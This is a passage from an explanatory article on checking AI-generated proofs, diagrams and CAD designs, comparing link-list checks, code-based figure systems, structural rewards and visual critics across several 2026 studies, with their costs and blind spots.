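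The exact statement also matters for OpenAI's Lean-checked proof about the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe fluid flow. The Next Web's *OpenAI publishes its Navier-Stokes proof* explains that the proof establishes statements C and D of the official Millennium Prize problem by showing that a fluid at rest can develop a singularity in finite time. A fluid at rest starts moving only if a force acts on it, so the proof doesn't settle whether a singularity can form without a force.

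To rely on a Lean-checked result, a person still has to read the final statement, the definitions it uses, and the list of axioms behind the proof, which Lean can print. This is usually far less work than reading the proof. If a model does this instead, it may misread the statement in the same way as the model that wrote it.

### Comparing a diagram's links with a list

A program can check a figure in a similar way if it has the figure's links as a list. Suppose a text about order handling requires five arrows, and the diagram also has five:

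| Required by the text | Drawn in the diagram |
|---|---|
| Receive order → check payment | Receive order → check payment |
| Check payment → pack goods | Pack goods → check payment |
| Check payment → cancel order | Check payment → cancel order |
| Pack goods → ship goods | Pack goods → ship goods |
| Ship goods → send receipt | Receive order → ship goods |

The program compares the lists in three steps:

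1. It removes the three links that appear in both lists. Two required links and two drawn links remain.
2. It looks for a remaining required link whose reverse is among the remaining drawn links. "Check payment → pack goods" is reversed.
3. It reports whatever is left. "Ship goods → send receipt" is missing, and "receive order → ship goods" is extra.

Counting the arrows would not have revealed any of these errors, because both lists have five. The comparison also shows the editor exactly which arrow to reverse, which to add and which to delete. The three correct arrows can stay as they are.

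The comparison is exact, but either list may be wrong. A model usually has to extract the required links from the text. If it leaves the same link out of both the list and the diagram, the check misses the error. The boxes also need fixed identifiers, or the program will treat "check payment" and "verify payment" as different boxes.

The list of drawn links should come from the file behind the figure, because any links a model misreads from a picture will end up in the list. Links are easier to extract from some file formats than others. PlantUML, a language for software diagrams, records a link as a pair of names. SVG, a common format for vector graphics, may record an arrow only as a line between two points, so a program has to work out which boxes the ends touch.

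### Figures kept as code

*Figures as Programs* (Liu, Dai and colleagues, 2026) describes FigTree, a system that writes scientific figures as SVG code. FigTree divides a figure into regions, and a separate agent draws each one. For arrows that leave a region, the region's agent marks named connection points, and the agent one level up draws the arrows between them. The agent drawing each of these arrows therefore has both endpoints, and no two agents draw the same arrow.

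The critic, Gemini 3.1 Pro, receives both the code and the rendered picture. Some defects, such as text that spills out of its box, are easier to find in the picture, and the code lets the critic identify which element to change. The generator edits only that element, for up to three rounds, and passes any unsolved problem to the agent above, which has more space to rearrange things. The critic also uses a checklist of common defects and repairs, which the system compiled earlier from a different set of figures.

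Liu and colleagues removed parts of the system one at a time. A model judge scored the results from 1 to 10:

| Version | Content | Structure | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full system | 8.50 | 8.18 | 8.38 |
| Without the critic loop | 8.34 | 7.80 | 7.86 |
| Without the rule for arrows between regions | 7.84 | 6.80 | 7.03 |
| Without the checklist | 3.27 | 3.93 | 4.43 |

In this system, preventing bad connections with a rule for drawing arrows added 1.38 points to the structure score, while reviewing them with a critic added only 0.38.

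The last row is odd because removing the critic's checklist should lower the score no more than removing the whole critic, yet it lowered the score more than seven times as much. Liu and colleagues conclude that the checklist helps the critic find and repair recurring errors, but that can't explain a score below 7.86. Either the critic made the results much worse without its checklist, or removing the checklist affected another part of the system.

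On PaperBanana's test, FigTree scored 46.2 for faithfulness and PaperBanana scored 31.5. Code alone doesn't explain the difference, because FigTree's drawing model, Claude Sonnet 4.6, scored only 30.8 when it wrote the whole SVG file in one attempt. GPT-Image-2, which produces ordinary images, also scored slightly higher than FigTree on the accuracy of connections in a separate rating (8.50 against 8.14). Code makes a wrong arrow easier to find and fix, but it doesn't prevent a model from drawing one.

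*LiveFigure* (Shao, Liu and colleagues, 2026) takes a similar approach with PowerPoint. The system writes a script that builds the figure from editable shapes and connectors. If the script crashes, the model receives the error message and repairs the code. Once the script runs, a vision-language model inspects the rendered figure and lists visible defects, such as a text box overlapping an arrow.

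The share of scripts that ran rose from 32.5% to 83.5% when the system gained a library of tested drawing functions and a record of past mistakes. Adding the visual review didn't change that share but raised the quality score from 6.78 to 7.28 out of 10. Seven researchers judged 80% of the figures fit to publish after at most 17 edits, compared with 24% of Nano Banana's images, which they couldn't edit this way.

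Neither check in LiveFigure is well suited to finding a reversed arrow. A script that draws an arrow backwards runs without an error, and the arrow may look neat. The visual critic, as Shao and colleagues define it, takes the rendered image as input, and the image doesn't show which way the text requires an arrow to point. But PowerPoint files store connectors separately from other shapes, so a program could extract the links and compare them with a list of expected links.

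### Scoring a diagram by its structure

In *A Formalism-Aware Reward Loop for Handwritten UML-to-PlantUML Generation*, Sadeghi, Scholz and Psoch-Bajraktari (2026) used a comparison of this kind to train a model to turn handwritten software diagrams into PlantUML code. They first trained Qwen3.5-4B to imitate correct examples, then used reinforcement learning with a reward based on the structure of its output.

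For class diagrams, the software compiled the model's code, extracted the classes and relations, and compared them with a human-written version. A relation counted only if it was the right kind and connected the right classes. Code that didn't compile scored zero for content.

Imitation training raised the model's score on relations from 37.6% to 83.6%, and the structural reward raised it only to 84.2%. The reward had no statistically detectable benefit on total scores for either type of diagram, though with only 15 test diagrams of each type, a small benefit could easily have gone undetected. Many of the remaining errors came from misreading fine details, such as the arrowhead that distinguishes inheritance from another relation. The reward can mark such a relation as wrong, but the model still has to read the arrowhead correctly to fix it.

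The comparison also penalised correct answers. In one process diagram, the model wrote a decision as a "switch" where the reference used an "if". The two versions had the same logic and rendered identically, but the mismatch lowered the structural score. In a correction loop, this would mean rejecting a correct answer. Across 120 outputs, the automatic scores agreed only moderately with the rankings of 26 people (a correlation of 0.57).

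### When a program has to read the picture

Bansal (2026), in *Sketch2Feedback*, tested a rule-based checker on images that imitated student drawings of forces and electric circuits. Image-processing software detected the arrows, wires and other parts. A program then assembled them into a graph and checked it against the rules for the exercise, and a small language model turned any violations into feedback. For comparison, the vision-language model LLaVA-1.5-7B looked for errors directly in the images. The table shows F1 scores on 40 test diagrams of each kind.

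| Error | Rule-based checker | LLaVA |
|---|---|---|
| Force in the wrong direction | 0.50 | 0 |
| Missing force | 0 | 0.75 |
| Extra force | 0 | 0.15 |
| Missing ground connection | 0.56 | 0.09 |
| Missing component | 0 | 0 |
| Reversed polarity | 0 | 0 |

The checker did better on wrong directions, the error most like a reversed arrow in a flow diagram. It caught no missing forces, because the detector couldn't distinguish an absent force from one it had failed to detect. On circuits, the detector reported parts that weren't there. The rules then flagged errors involving those parts, and the language model explained these false errors clearly.

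Bansal reports a 92.5% hallucination rate on circuits, defined as the share of reported errors that weren't real. But the same results give a precision of 52%, which would put that share at 48%. Even at 48%, it would be dangerous for an automatic editor to act on the checker's feedback. Both models are small and old, and a better detector might remove many false alarms. Tool-based verifiers also gave little gain in the TikZ study by Reux and colleagues, where the tools had to analyse rendered images.

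### Measuring a shape and looking at it

In CAD, a program can measure the designed object. *CADSmith* (2026) returns exact dimensions, the volume, whether the solid is valid, and comments from a visual judge. This feedback raised the median overlap between the generated and intended shapes from 0.81 for a single attempt to 0.96, where 1 is a perfect match. The comparison doesn't separate the effect of the measurements from that of the judge.

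Other studies differ on whether pictures help. In *Text-to-CAD Evaluation with CADTests*, test results improved the designs but rendered views didn't, although the researchers tried the views only briefly because they were costly. *ArtisanCAD* (2026) shows a model eight views of each design because a design can run without errors and still not match the user's intent.

de Curtò, Guillén and de Zarzà (2026), in *Foundation Models for Automatic CAD Generation*, compared the two kinds of feedback using seven models and 97 parts, such as plates with bolt holes. One version gave the models only computed feedback, such as missing features and holes too close to an edge. The other added comments from a vision-language model. Each model could revise a design up to three times.

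With computed feedback alone, the four best models reached their highest score at the first revision on 62% to 83% of the parts, and their average scores then fell. With visual comments, DeepSeek-V3.2 and Qwen3-235B reached their highest score at the second revision on 53% to 55% of the parts and at the third on another 31% to 38%. de Curtò and colleagues conclude that computed feedback helps models fix definite violations quickly, while visual comments help them improve over more rounds.

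The scoring makes this conclusion less certain. The visual critic's own rating made up 20% of the score in the second version, so some of the later gains may reflect designs that better fit the critic's criteria. The revision prompt also told models to round the edges of any design that lacked rounding, whether or not the user had asked for it, which contradicts the specification of any part meant to have square edges.

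The study also reports that the visual critic favoured shapes that failed geometric validation. In the version with visual comments, the INTELLECT model produced a usable shape for only 28 of the 97 parts, the fewest of any model, but the critic gave it the second-highest average rating. However, a design that produces no shape can't be rendered, so if the average covers only the 28 that worked, it doesn't show how the critic would rate the failures.

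Geometric validation also misses a large class of errors, because a plate with a missing hole is still a valid solid. All 512 shapes that the seven models produced with visual comments were closed, valid solids, yet even the four best models scored only about 0.88 out of 1 for the requested features.

### Choosing a check and paying for it

The table matches common errors with checks that can find them.

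| Error | Suitable check | Main cost | What can still pass |
|---|---|---|---|
| Code crashes or gives a wrong result | Run it against tests | Writing tests with correct expected results | Errors on untested inputs |
| Invalid step in a proof | Check it in Lean | Translating the proof into Lean | A statement that differs from the intended one |
| Missing, extra or reversed link | Compare lists of links | Preparing the required list and keeping the figure as code | A link left out of both lists |
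| Wrong dimension or missing hole | Measure the shape with a program | Recording the required measurements | Anything nobody chose to measure |
| Overlapping or cut-off elements | Show the rendered figure to a vision-language model | Extra model calls in every round | Small errors in the connections |

Lean takes the most time of the exact checks. GPT-6 Astra needed another 17 hours to translate the Navier–Stokes proof into Lean and verify it, according to The Next Web. The computed feedback in the CAD study took less than a second and needed no extra model calls.

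Figures fall in between. LiveFigure costs about $0.80 per figure, including $0.59 for a first version that needs no repairs. Each round of fixing a crash adds about 3.5 cents, and each round of visual review adds 7 cents. Checking one list of links against another costs almost nothing by comparison, but someone has to make sure the required list is right. For the 20-arrow diagram, a person could check 20 short lines against the text once, and a program could then test every later draft against those lines.

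The link comparison takes little compute, so it makes sense to run it before the visual review and again after each repair. Moving a box to fix an overlap can detach an arrow, and the visual critic may miss the error.
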